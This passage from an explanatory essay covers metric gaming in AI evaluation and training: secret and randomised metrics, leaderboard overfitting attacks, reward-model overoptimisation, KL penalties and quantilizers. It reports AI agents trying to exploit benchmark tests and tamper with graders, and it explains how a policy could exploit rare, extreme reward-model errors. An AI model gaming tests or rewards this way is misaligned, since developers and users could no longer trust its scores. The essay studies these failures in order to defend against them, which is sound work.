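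More recent experiments support the cautious view. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgements of four models from different developers, including the model in training. Accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's score kept rising. This evidence is persuasive because the correct answers are known, so the decline could be detected without a fallible judge. It also suggests that using models pretrained by different companies isn't enough to prevent this problem.

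Afrin and Shihab tested ways of combining five judges' scores by using them to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. Ranking the answers by their plain average score led to a correct choice for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge and 10.8% for ranking each answer by the lowest score any judge gave it. None of these differences was statistically clear. The test could easily have missed a modest advantage for one method, because it had few problems and used a weak model that was right 3% of the time.

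Ensembles of graders are worth using when they are cheap to run, since they usually perform better than a single grader. But a company that already uses four AI judges would probably learn more from asking a few customers than from adding a fifth judge.

### Weights and minimum thresholds

Aggregating different goals is harder than averaging graders, because someone has to decide how much each goal matters. A weighted score has this form:

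score = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

In a weighted score, the weights determine how much of a gain on one metric makes up for a loss on another. If solved problems have a weight of 0.8 and privacy 0.2, one extra point for solved problems makes up for losing four points on privacy. Data can help to choose weights when the score has to predict a later outcome, but data can't settle how much privacy is worth, and choosing equal weights is also a value judgement.

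The stated weights can also be misleading. If speed and accuracy each count for half, but speed scores range from 20 to 90 and accuracy scores only from 88 to 92, speed will decide almost every ranking. Suppliers will work on whichever metric gives them the most points for the least effort, unless the designer makes the weights unpredictable.

An average lets a strength in one area hide a failure in another. The table compares two versions of a support assistant, with a minimum of 70 on every metric.

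| Version | Problems solved | Policy stated correctly | Privacy protected | Average | Meets every minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 95 | 50 | 81 | No |
| B | 80 | 78 | 76 | 78 | Yes |

Version A has the highest average score, although it often fails to protect privacy. A minimum threshold for privacy rules it out, however well it does on other metrics. The company can set such thresholds for failures it won't accept, then rank the remaining versions by weighted score to handle ordinary trade-offs.

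Thresholds also have a perverse effect. They make performance cluster near the target, as Thomas and Uminsky note, citing Bevan and Hood's study of English health care. A supplier that scores 90 on privacy has little reason to stay there if 70 is enough. Using many thresholds can also reject good systems by accident. If a sound system has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests through measurement error, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Thresholds therefore work best for a few serious failures that the company can measure precisely.

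### When a total reverses the ranking

Aggregation can mislead even when every case has the same weight and every measurement is correct. In Simpson's paradox, one option does better in every group but worse overall, because the groups have different sizes. Suppose two assistants each handle 1,000 tickets:

| | Easy tickets solved | Hard tickets solved | All tickets solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 810 of 900 (90%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |
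| Assistant B | 190 of 200 (95%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 590 of 1,000 (59%) |

Assistant B is better at both kinds of ticket, but looks much worse overall because it gets most of the hard ones. Manheim cites Leibowitz and Kelley, who found this pattern in education rankings: some diverse areas had poor overall results but served every group of pupils better than some areas that ranked higher.

The company could avoid the reversal by giving both assistants the same tickets or by weighting both sets of results to the same mix of easy and hard tickets. With half easy and half hard tickets, A would solve 65% and B 72.5%. Reporting the success rates for easy and hard tickets separately would also have revealed the problem.

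Splitting the results by difficulty can mislead, though. Suppose the company sent both assistants similar customers, but B's confusing first replies turned easy problems into hard ones. Comparing the assistants only on tickets of equal difficulty would hide the harm B caused, so the overall rate would be the fairer comparison. The company has to find out why the assistants' mixes of easy and hard problems differ before choosing which figure to use.

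## Hiding, delaying or randomising the metric

A supplier that knows every metric, weight and threshold can work out the easiest way to score well, however many metrics there are. For example, *U.S. News* published the weights in its ranking of American law schools, including 25% for how selective a school was. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how, in response, some schools cut their number of full-time students to raise the median test score, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment figure.

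Nobody can tailor their work to a metric they don't know, so a designer can limit gaming by keeping the metric secret, choosing it after the work is done, or randomly selecting which parts of the work count.

A metric is harder to hide from a model in training than from a person. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not the model knows the rule. A secret grader therefore gives little protection if developers use it as a reward. The metric stays hidden only if its scores don't influence training or which version developers choose.

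### Private test questions

A school exam is the standard example of a secret metric. Students know the syllabus but not the questions, so the safest plan is to learn all of it. Manheim argues that a secret metric works only if people understand the goal, since students who didn't know the subject of an exam wouldn't know what to study. The details must also be hard to guess. Secrecy is easier when the aim is to measure people rather than motivate them, because the evaluator may not need to show them the results.

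The organiser of an AI benchmark can publish a description and some sample questions while keeping the real questions private. The private questions can still leak into training data. To test a model that runs on its developer's computers, the organiser has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep a copy. It wouldn't have the answers, but it could pay experts to write them.

Manheim expects a metric to become harder to keep secret as people receive rewards and work out what earned them, so he recommends using a secret metric once and then changing it. He also warns that whoever keeps the secret may benefit from high scores, or that participants may persuade that person to cheat.

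### How scores reveal the answers

Every leaderboard score reveals some information about the test set, even if nobody leaks the questions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that a participant can exploit this without looking at the data.

Suppose a competition has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers. A participant submits many lists of random guesses and keeps those that score above 50%. Each of these lists matches slightly more than half of the hidden answers by chance, so a majority vote among them on each question matches even more. After 400 submissions the vote would score about 57%, and after 1,000 about 61%. It would still score 50% on new questions, because the participant has learned nothing about the task. Kaggle limited how often people could submit and rounded scores to five decimal places, but this rounding is far too fine to stop the attack.

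Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it clearly beats the participant's previous best. Let R be the lowest error rate reported to the participant so far, and η a margin that the organiser chooses. The Ladder calculates the new submission's error rate on the hidden answers and then follows this rule:

- If the new rate is below R − η, report it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
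- Otherwise, report R again.

If R is 20% and the margin is 1 percentage point, a submission with an error rate of 19.6% gets the same reply as one with 35%. A submission with an error rate of 18.7% gets a reply of 19%. Random guesses rarely beat the previous best by the margin, and each success makes another less likely, so the attacker learns very little.

Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's largest error, with k submissions and n test questions, grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3). Under the attack, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows as √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes the ordinary leaderboard's error about ten times as large, but raises the limit on the Ladder's error by only about 26%.

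They also developed a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, and ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition. A few entries in the top ten moved by one or two places, and the differences between the two leaderboards were not statistically significant. That competition had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard that is already accurate. The evidence that it protects against overfitting comes from the proof and from simulated attacks, in which its scores stayed close to the true values while Kaggle's became strongly inflated.

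The Ladder has two main drawbacks. A participant who improves in small steps gets no feedback until the steps add up to more than the margin. The organiser also needs a lot of test data, especially if participants can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test questions needed to keep the error within ε grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many questions, and a participant with ten accounts could force the organiser to use ten times as many.

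People are in effect already following the Ladder's rule when they use a test set only to check whether their latest version clearly beats their previous best. This may partly explain why earlier research found so little overfitting on Kaggle. However, the Ladder limits only what people learn from scores, so it doesn't help if a model has trained on the test questions.

### New questions and hidden cases

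The remedy for leaked questions is to replace them. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, that collect new tasks for this reason. The paper's own benchmark tests whether AI agents can repair broken software systems. Two of its three applications are public, so Fu and colleagues put new faults into them and block the agents' access to code-hosting sites. They can also adjust the faults to make several variants of one task, which takes less work than inventing a new task each time.

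Renewing the questions makes scores harder to compare. If model A scored 60% on the March questions and model B scored 65% on the June questions, B might be better or the June questions might be easier. The organiser can find out by running A on the June questions, if A is still available.

Another approach is to give agents some cases to practise on and score them on others. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. An agent can test its work on the provided cases as often as it likes, but can't see or query the hidden ones. On the 21 tasks where the researchers compared the two sets, finished work scored an average of 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones.

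Only part of that difference comes from agents fitting their work too closely to the examples. The average gap was 23.8 points in tasks where the hidden cases differed from the examples by design, but 10.6 points in the nine tasks where the examples and hidden cases came from the same source. In five of those nine, the gap was at most 3.1 points.

The hidden cases changed the scores much more than the ranking. The 14 models ranked in almost the same order on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The main exception was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 35 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones and would have ranked fifth instead of eighth if only the provided cases had counted. A buyer who used the provided cases just to find the best model would usually have reached a similar conclusion, but would have expected much better work than the models delivered.

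### Choosing the metric after the work is done

In post hoc specification, the evaluator decides on the metric only after seeing the results. Nobody can leak a metric that doesn't exist yet, and the evaluator can respond to gaming they hadn't foreseen.

A company might collect four measures of its AI supplier's work and reserve the right to drop any that the supplier has gamed. Manheim points out that the mere possibility of a measure being dropped discourages gaming. Suppose the supplier could add 20 points to one of four equally weighted measures by gaming it, which would raise its average by 5 points. If the company would notice and drop the measure 60% of the time, the expected gain is only 2 points (0.4 × 5). The supplier would then do better not to game the measure if the same effort spent on honest work would raise its average by more than 2 points.

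The evaluator can use this freedom to justify a decision they have already made. Suppose supplier A scores 90 for solving problems and 60 for politeness, while supplier B scores 70 and 85. With equal weights, B wins by 77.5 to 75. If problem solving counts for 60%, A wins by 78 to 76. Both sets of weights are reasonable, so an evaluator who sees the results before choosing the weights can pick whichever supplier they prefer.

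Manheim suggests limiting the choice, for instance to dropping parts of a total that everyone agreed on beforehand, or to changing only the weights. In the example, changing only the weights still leaves the manager a lot of power, so it would be safer to restrict them to dropping measures for stated reasons.

The delay is another drawback, because people learn less from late feedback. Post hoc specification is also unsuitable as a reward in reinforcement learning, which needs a score for each attempt during training. It is better suited to occasional decisions, such as which version to release or whether to accept a benchmark result.

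### Reviewing recorded runs before accepting a score

AI agents usually leave a record of the commands they ran, so an evaluator can check for cheating before accepting a score. For OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues had language models read all 2,912 runs, and people then checked each finding that counted. They found attempts to exploit the test in 38 runs, or 1.3%. Thirty of these had already scored zero, and the researchers set the other eight to zero. This lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points and did not change the rankings.

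The review was needed even though the effect was small, because nobody could have known the result without reading the runs. The benchmark's other defences probably helped keep the number low. Its grader ran separately from the agents' workspace, and attempts to tamper with the grader never raised a score.

The reliability of a review depends on its reviewers. Fu and colleagues used four AI models to judge the 3,000 runs in Incident-Arena. The table covers the 2,272 runs that all four models scored. The rest were missing at least one judgement, mainly because a model refused to give one.

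| Judge | Flagged as suspicious or worse | Rated as an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

Cancelling every flagged run would remove about 340 scores using the most lenient judge and about 1,550 using the strictest. The judges agreed more on how to rank the runs by suspicion, so most of their disagreement was about how suspicious a run had to be to get flagged. The data can't show which judge was right.

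Much of the flagged behaviour had no effect on the outcome, so a rule that cancelled every flagged score would be too harsh. Cole and colleagues' narrower rule cancelled a score only if the cheating was intentional and reached the graded work. An organiser should write such a rule before seeing who would lose points. The choice of rule can change results greatly, as METR's widely differing time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol show.

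### Testing a random selection

An evaluator who can't test everything can choose at random what to test. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, studies when this works better than announcing the test, using the example of police trying to stop speeding. If there are many police, it is best to keep their locations secret, because drivers will then obey the limit everywhere. If there are very few, drivers who don't know where the police are may speed everywhere, so announcing the locations at least stops speeding in those places.

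The working paper *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004) applies the same model to exams. Suppose an evaluator tests m of n skills. The student earns a reward K for each tested skill they have learned, and learning a skill takes effort V. If the evaluator announces the tested skills, the student learns them when V < K and ignores the rest. If the evaluator draws them at random, learning a skill earns (m/n)K on average, so the student learns every skill when V < (m/n)K and none when V is higher.

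Suppose a company can test an AI supplier's assistant on only three of ten skills. The supplier earns 10 for each tested skill the assistant has, and teaching it a skill costs the supplier either 2 or 4. Lazear's general model also allows an intermediate option, in which the company announces a shorter list and draws the tested skills from it.

| What the company announces | Expected pay per listed skill | Skills taught at a cost of 2 | Skills taught at a cost of 4 |
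|---|---|---|---|
| The three skills it will test | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Seven skills, from which it will draw three | 4.3 | 7 | 7 |
| All ten skills, from which it will draw three | 3 | 10 | 0 |

Drawing from all ten skills works best if they are cheap to teach, but if each costs 4, the supplier teaches none of them, because the expected pay per skill is only 3. Announcing the three skills is safer, but the supplier teaches only those three. If the cost is 4, the seven-skill list is the best option. The company could also raise the reward to 14, which would make each of the ten skills worth 4.2 on average, so the supplier would teach them all.

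The example assumes that every skill costs the same to teach. In practice, a supplier facing a draw from all ten would teach only those that cost less than 3, so the company would have to offer more for difficult skills that matter.

Checks can also vary over time. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that occasional periods of intense surveillance can be part of the best policing strategy, and finds support for this theory in Belgian traffic data. A company with few reviewers could check one randomly chosen week thoroughly instead of a few tickets every day, though a result about drivers may not apply unchanged to AI suppliers.

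Random testing mainly saves money. Testing three of the ten skills at random, with a reward of 10 each, gives the same average reward as testing all ten with a reward of 3 each, but takes only 30% of the tests. If expert grading is expensive during training, a developer can likewise have experts grade a random sample of a model's answers, as long as the model gets no information about which answers they will grade. The rewards will be noisier, so training may need more attempts.

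### Randomising the weights

An evaluator can also measure everything but randomise the weights. Ederer and colleagues study this approach with a worker who has two tasks and knows which one is easier. The employer doesn't know which is easier and wants a balance of both.

Suppose a supplier can divide 10 units of effort between accuracy and politeness. If the company pays 5 for each unit on either task, any division earns 50, so the supplier puts everything into whichever is easier. Now suppose the company tosses a coin after the work is done to decide which task pays 9 per unit and which pays 1. Putting all the effort into one task earns either 90 or 10, while an even split earns 50 for certain. A supplier that dislikes risk will choose the even split, or something close to it.

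The company has to pay for this, because a supplier that dislikes risk will want more money to accept an uncertain fee. Ederer and colleagues prove that some scheme with known weights can always produce the same total effort with less risk. Random weights are therefore worthwhile only if the better balance is worth more than the extra pay. A scheme with known weights is better if the worker has no private information about the tasks, has little aversion to risk, or if the employer doesn't gain much from balance. Random weights can win in these cases:

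- The worker finds one task only slightly easier than the other.
- The worker strongly dislikes risk, and the employer can measure performance precisely.
- Measurement errors are small, or errors on the two tasks are strongly correlated.

The condition about risk is a problem for AI because reinforcement learning usually aims for the highest average reward. An even chance of 90 or 10 is worth the same as a certain 50, so random weights would give a model no more reason to balance two tasks than equal weights would. A developer who wants balance could instead reward the model based on the weaker of its two results. Random weights are more promising for influencing the company that supplies the model, since its managers may worry about losing a contract.

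Manheim notes that randomisation can also help an organisation choose between two metrics. The organisation can assign the metrics to different groups at random, then compare how well each group achieves the goal.

### Openness against robustness

The main objection to keeping a metric secret is that secrecy can also hide the metric's flaws. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) draws lessons for AI from computer security, where experts long ago stopped relying on secrecy as the main defence. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a system's design can make an attack harder, but argue that it creates a false sense of security and keeps out people who might find and report faults.

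Private benchmarks are harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI and others found faulty tests in SWE-bench because they had access to its tasks. If the tasks had been private, the faults might have gone unnoticed for longer. Outsiders also can't reproduce a score without seeing the questions.

Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher should be secure even if everything about it except the key is public, applies only partly to metrics. A metric is usually an imperfect proxy for the goal, so full knowledge of it will show people where the two differ. The closest equivalent is to publish the goal, the scoring method and the rules, and keep only the particular questions or the random draw secret.

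Hiding a metric can also be unfair, because people can't prepare properly for a test or easily challenge the result if they don't know the criteria. Manheim adds that transparency is sometimes a legal requirement. Secrecy also gives an advantage to anyone with inside knowledge. If one developer has seen the private questions and its rivals haven't, the developers' scores are less comparable than they would be on a public test.

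A trusted third party can reduce several of these problems. It can hold the questions, run every model under the same conditions and let independent experts inspect the test in confidence. Manheim recommends that someone uninvolved also make any post hoc choices. But if the third party's income comes from the companies it tests, it has a reason to please them.

Delayed publication lets outsiders check a benchmark later. Security researchers commonly report a flaw privately to the product's maker, then publish it once there has been time for a fix. A benchmark organiser could similarly use a set of questions privately for a year, then publish it with the answers and recorded runs. Outsiders could then find mistakes, though perhaps too late to change decisions based on the scores. The next set would have to be substantially new, because models might train on the old one.

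The best safeguard for choices the evaluator makes later is to announce the procedure in advance. A company could tell its supplier in January that it will use four named measures, that an outside auditor may drop one if more than 5% of sampled tickets show gaming, and that a public lottery draw in April will set the weights within stated limits. The supplier couldn't predict the exact metric, but it could check afterwards that the company had followed the rules. Manheim similarly suggests that fixing the method of randomisation beforehand can remove suspicions of corruption.

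Hiding a metric can't correct it if it measures the wrong thing. The health algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need would have disadvantaged Black patients just as much if nobody outside the company had known how it worked, and researchers would have found it harder to discover why.

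## Limiting how hard a metric is optimised

A designer who has no better metric and can't hide the current one can still optimise it less. Mild optimisation often serves the goal even where strong optimisation harms it, so the designer needs to know roughly where the harm begins. In 2022, three researchers at OpenAI measured this for language models.

### The gold reward model experiment

Developers would have to keep paying people to judge a language model's answers to find out when training against a reward model starts to make them worse, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. A smaller model's score served as the metric, and the gold model's score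 represented the goal.

They raised the metric in two ways: by best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, and by reinforcement learning. Both methods move the answers away from what the original model would have written, and the usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Q(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, P(x) is the new probability, and the sum runs over all possible answers. If nothing changes, the divergence is 0. Suppose the original model wrote short and long answers equally often, and the only change is that 90% are now long. The divergence is then 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

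As the divergence grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the metric generally kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the change in the gold score, R:

best of n: R = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The numbers a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a is how fast the goal improves at first, and b is how fast over-optimisation cancels the improvement. The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero:

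best of n: a − 2bd = 0, so d = a/(2b) and R = a²/(4b)

reinforcement learning: a − b log d − b = 0, so d = exp(a/b − 1) and R = b exp(a/b − 1)

If a is 1 and b is 0.25 for best-of-n selection, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
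| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from ten, and requires generating 6,000 times as many answers. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is 7.4, and falls to zero when the divergence reaches about 55.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This makes the curve more convincing than one that only fits existing data. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores, but fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely helped reward models of any size. They also tried a larger language model, which gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence. They compared only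 two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much more capable models.

The gold model is itself a proxy. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48, and the best of 100 was a remark about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. But the best of 30,000, about a pothole, scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. A person would probably prefer the sponge, and the experiment can't detect this kind of error. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the curves may not hold for stronger models.

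### Stopping early

The simplest way to use these results is to stop optimising near the peak. The metric's own score keeps rising past that point, so it can't be used to find the peak. In the training job that *EvalStop* (2026) describes, the score on a separate test of the model's work peaks about 55% of the way through and then falls, while the reward model's score continues to improve. EvalStop ends the job when the score on the separate test falls, whereas a scheduler guided by the reward score would give the job more computing power.

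The separate test has to be closer to the goal than the metric is. It also has to be precise, because a developer who stops at the first dip in its score may be reacting to noise.

If no such test exists, the developer can set a cautious stopping rule in advance. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested one in simulated environments. The rule prevented over-optimisation in every case, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. That is a large loss when the metric is good, but it may be acceptable when a failure would be irreversible.

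A developer can also stop, collect new ratings of the model's current answers, and train a new reward model before continuing. Suppose k equal stages cover the distance d, and the curve for reinforcement learning starts afresh each time. The total gain is then:

k × (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

With the earlier numbers, four stages would raise the gain at d = 2.7 from about 1.4 to 3.2. This estimate is optimistic. Gao and colleagues assume that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the distances can be added together, and they expect the formula to fail when stages become very short.

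### Penalising distance from a reference model

Another option is to charge the model for moving away from a reference model, which is often the same model before reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(new model‖reference model)

The constant β sets how large the penalty is for a given distance from the reference model. The penalty makes sense because a reward model is most reliable on answers similar to those it was trained on, and the reference model's answers usually are.

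Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping. It made the gold score settle sooner, but the score at any given divergence was no better than without it. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

KL divergence is also a crude measure of danger, because harmless changes of wording can produce a large divergence, while a small, targeted change could greatly alter what the model does. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) therefore replaces the usual word-by-word penalty with one on the overall distribution of answers, which is meant to leave the model more freedom.

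A more serious problem arises when the reward model's errors have heavy tails, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can then gain as much reward as it likes while staying as close to the reference model as it likes. Let F(t) be the probability that the reference model's answer scores above t. Suppose training raises this probability to c/t and scales down all other answers in proportion. The average score rises by about c or more, because an extra c/t of the answers now score above t. The cost is approximately:

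KL ≈ (c/t) log((c/t)/F(t))

The table shows the divergence needed to gain 10 points (c = 10), first for scores that follow a power law and then for scores with a light, exponential tail.

| t | New probability of scoring above t | KL if F(t) = 1/t³ | KL if F(t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the power law, one extremely overrated answer in 100,000 is enough to produce the whole gain, and it adds almost nothing to the penalty. The other answers don't improve, so progress toward the goal stays about the same. With the exponential tail, the same gain always requires about 10 units of divergence, so a penalty can prevent it.

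Kwa and colleagues prove that such a policy exists, but training may not find it. They also searched for text that one open-source reward model badly overrates. The best example they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 units of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. A KL penalty would easily prevent this, but a better search might find a worse case.

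*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which gives a larger penalty for making rare answers much more common. The paper proves that the reward is then bounded at a fixed distance, although the proof's condition on the tails excludes the power law in the table. Developers can also cap the reward, so that extreme errors add no reward beyond the cap. But a cap can introduce a new flaw. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent would have no reason to avoid losses beyond the cap.

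Strong penalties have drawbacks even when they work. In one test in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was already making a model less likely to cheat. A strong KL penalty pulled the model back towards its original version, which removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Developers don't always use the KL penalty now. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs that succeeded without it, including one that graded answers by fixed rules. It calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", because limiting how far a model moves doesn't correct the metric. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the KL penalty with a method that penalises large gradients during training. The gradient penalty did best in most settings,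 and its advantage was largest with weak reward models. With the strongest reward model, a KL penalty with regular updates to the reference model did slightly better.

Limiting how hard a metric is optimised does not make an unreliable metric reliable. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore recommends changing the reward itself as well as limiting how far training can move the model.

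### Accepting anything good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that meets a fixed standard instead of looking for the best one. Manheim suggests it as a remedy for excessive optimisation. For example, salespeople who get a bonus for reaching a target have less reason to steal credit from colleagues or pester customers than those who earn more for every sale.

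With a threshold, the pressure to game a metric is strongest just below the cutoff. Suppose a company pays its AI supplier a bonus if the assistant solves at least 800 of 1,000 tickets. A supplier at 795 has a strong reason to make five more tickets look solved, while one at 500 or 900 has almost no reason to game the count or improve the assistant.

A limit can also become a target. Manheim cites Steven Shorrock's example of airline crews, whose duty hours have a legal maximum. Once airlines had to log the hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the maximum as possible, and crews may now be more overworked than before.

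Easy targets also cause complacency. Under some climate agreements, countries that beat their emissions goals could transfer credits to countries that missed theirs. The goals were not ambitious, so there were too many credits and nobody had a reason to attempt harder projects. Manheim thinks a tax on emissions might have worked better, because it rewards every further reduction.

For AI, the threshold also can't be too high, because if errors have heavy tails, picking at random among outputs above a very high threshold can be no better than picking at random from all outputs. A plain satisficing rule doesn't require a random pick, so an agent could satisfy it by choosing the highest-scoring option or by building another agent that maximises the metric.

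### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a more precise alternative, the quantilizer, by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the answers human support staff would write. It ranks these by the metric and picks at random from the top fraction q, so q = 0.1 means the top 10%. With q = 1 it imitates the staff, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring answer they might give.

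The random choice limits the harm. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and h(a) ≥ 0 the harm that the metric misses. The quantilizer gives no probability to actions below the cut-off. It multiplies the probabilities above the cut-off by 1/q so that they add up to 1, and an action exactly at the cut-off gets at most that much. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

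Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Multiplying by the harm and adding up all the actions gives the bound:

expected harm = Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)h(a)

Suppose one staff answer in 10,000 causes 1,000 units of harm and the rest cause none, so the average harm is 0.1 units per answer. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected harm of at most 1 unit per answer, even if the metric ranks every harmful answer at the top. A maximiser might pick a harmful answer every time, which would make its expected harm 1,000 units per answer.

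The bound can also help a designer choose q. Suppose the staff's answers have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and an average harm of 1 on the same scale. The top fraction q then has an average score of 100 − 50q and an average harm of at most 1/q.

| q | Average score | Largest expected harm | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 0.14 | 93 | 7 | 86 |
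| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |

The guarantee is best when q is about 0.14. If the average harm were 0.01 instead of 1, the best q would be about 0.014, so the company could safely optimise ten times as hard.

A quantilizer limits how much the probability of any single action can rise, whereas a KL penalty limits only the average change. In the power-law example with t = 1,000, training raised the probability of an overrated answer from one in a billion to one in 100. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise it to at most one in 100 million.

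Best-of-n selection has a similar guarantee. The harm from the chosen answer can't exceed the total harm from all n answers, so the expected harm is at most n times the average harm of a single answer. Picking the best of ten answers is therefore a practical substitute for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

A quantilizer's safety depends on its trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this distribution to a large heap of apples containing one rotten one, where a random pick is very likely safe even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple. The paper leaves open where trusted distributions come from. Support staff can supply one for ordinary complaints, but not for tasks that no human can do. If the distribution already contains a lot of harm, the quantilizer may multiply it.

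MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Risk can also compound over repeated choices. If an agent applies q = 0.1 separately at each of three steps, a harmful sequence can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely.

The bound also assumes that the metric misses only harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers metrics that can also miss benefits. For instance, staff might routinely warn customers about a dangerous fault, but if warnings don't add to the score, the top-scoring answers could be the ones without them. Carey proves that if neither the missed benefits nor the missed harms have a limit, only imitating the trusted distribution has a guarantee. If the harms have a limit but the benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or maximising, not from a quantilizer.

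He also tested quantilizers in three simple games with flawed metrics, using human play as the trusted distribution. In one, the metric rewarded a jumping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise it leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximising agents in all three games. But only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 in the robot game did substantially better than plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which the theory offered a guarantee. The experiments support limiting optimisation, but they give little reason to prefer a quantilizer to imitation.

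Limiting optimisation may also make a system much less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that agents that optimise less strongly would plan and act worse at everything, and that the gain in safety is unlikely to justify this loss. It presents limiting how far ahead outcomes count in training as more promising, because training then can't reward a model for an elaborate scheme that succeeds only many steps later. The paper cites experiments in which this approach, combined with approval of each step, prevented such schemes in language-model agents. The approach doesn't prevent gaming that is rewarded immediately.

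### Keeping a measure for monitoring only

A measure does less damage when nobody gains by raising it. Manheim recommends using many measures for feedback instead of rewards. For example, an employer could use performance figures to match struggling employees with mentors who are doing well, instead of using them to set bonuses.

A monitoring measure can be useful even if it doesn't explain what went wrong. Manheim compares it to a noise from a car engine, which rarely identifies the fault but is very good at revealing that there is one. A company could train its support assistant on graded answers and separately phone 50 customers a week to ask how satisfied they are. If the grades rise while satisfaction falls, somebody should read the conversations to find out why.

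Training against a monitoring signal can make it uninformative, so a developer has to keep it out of the reward.

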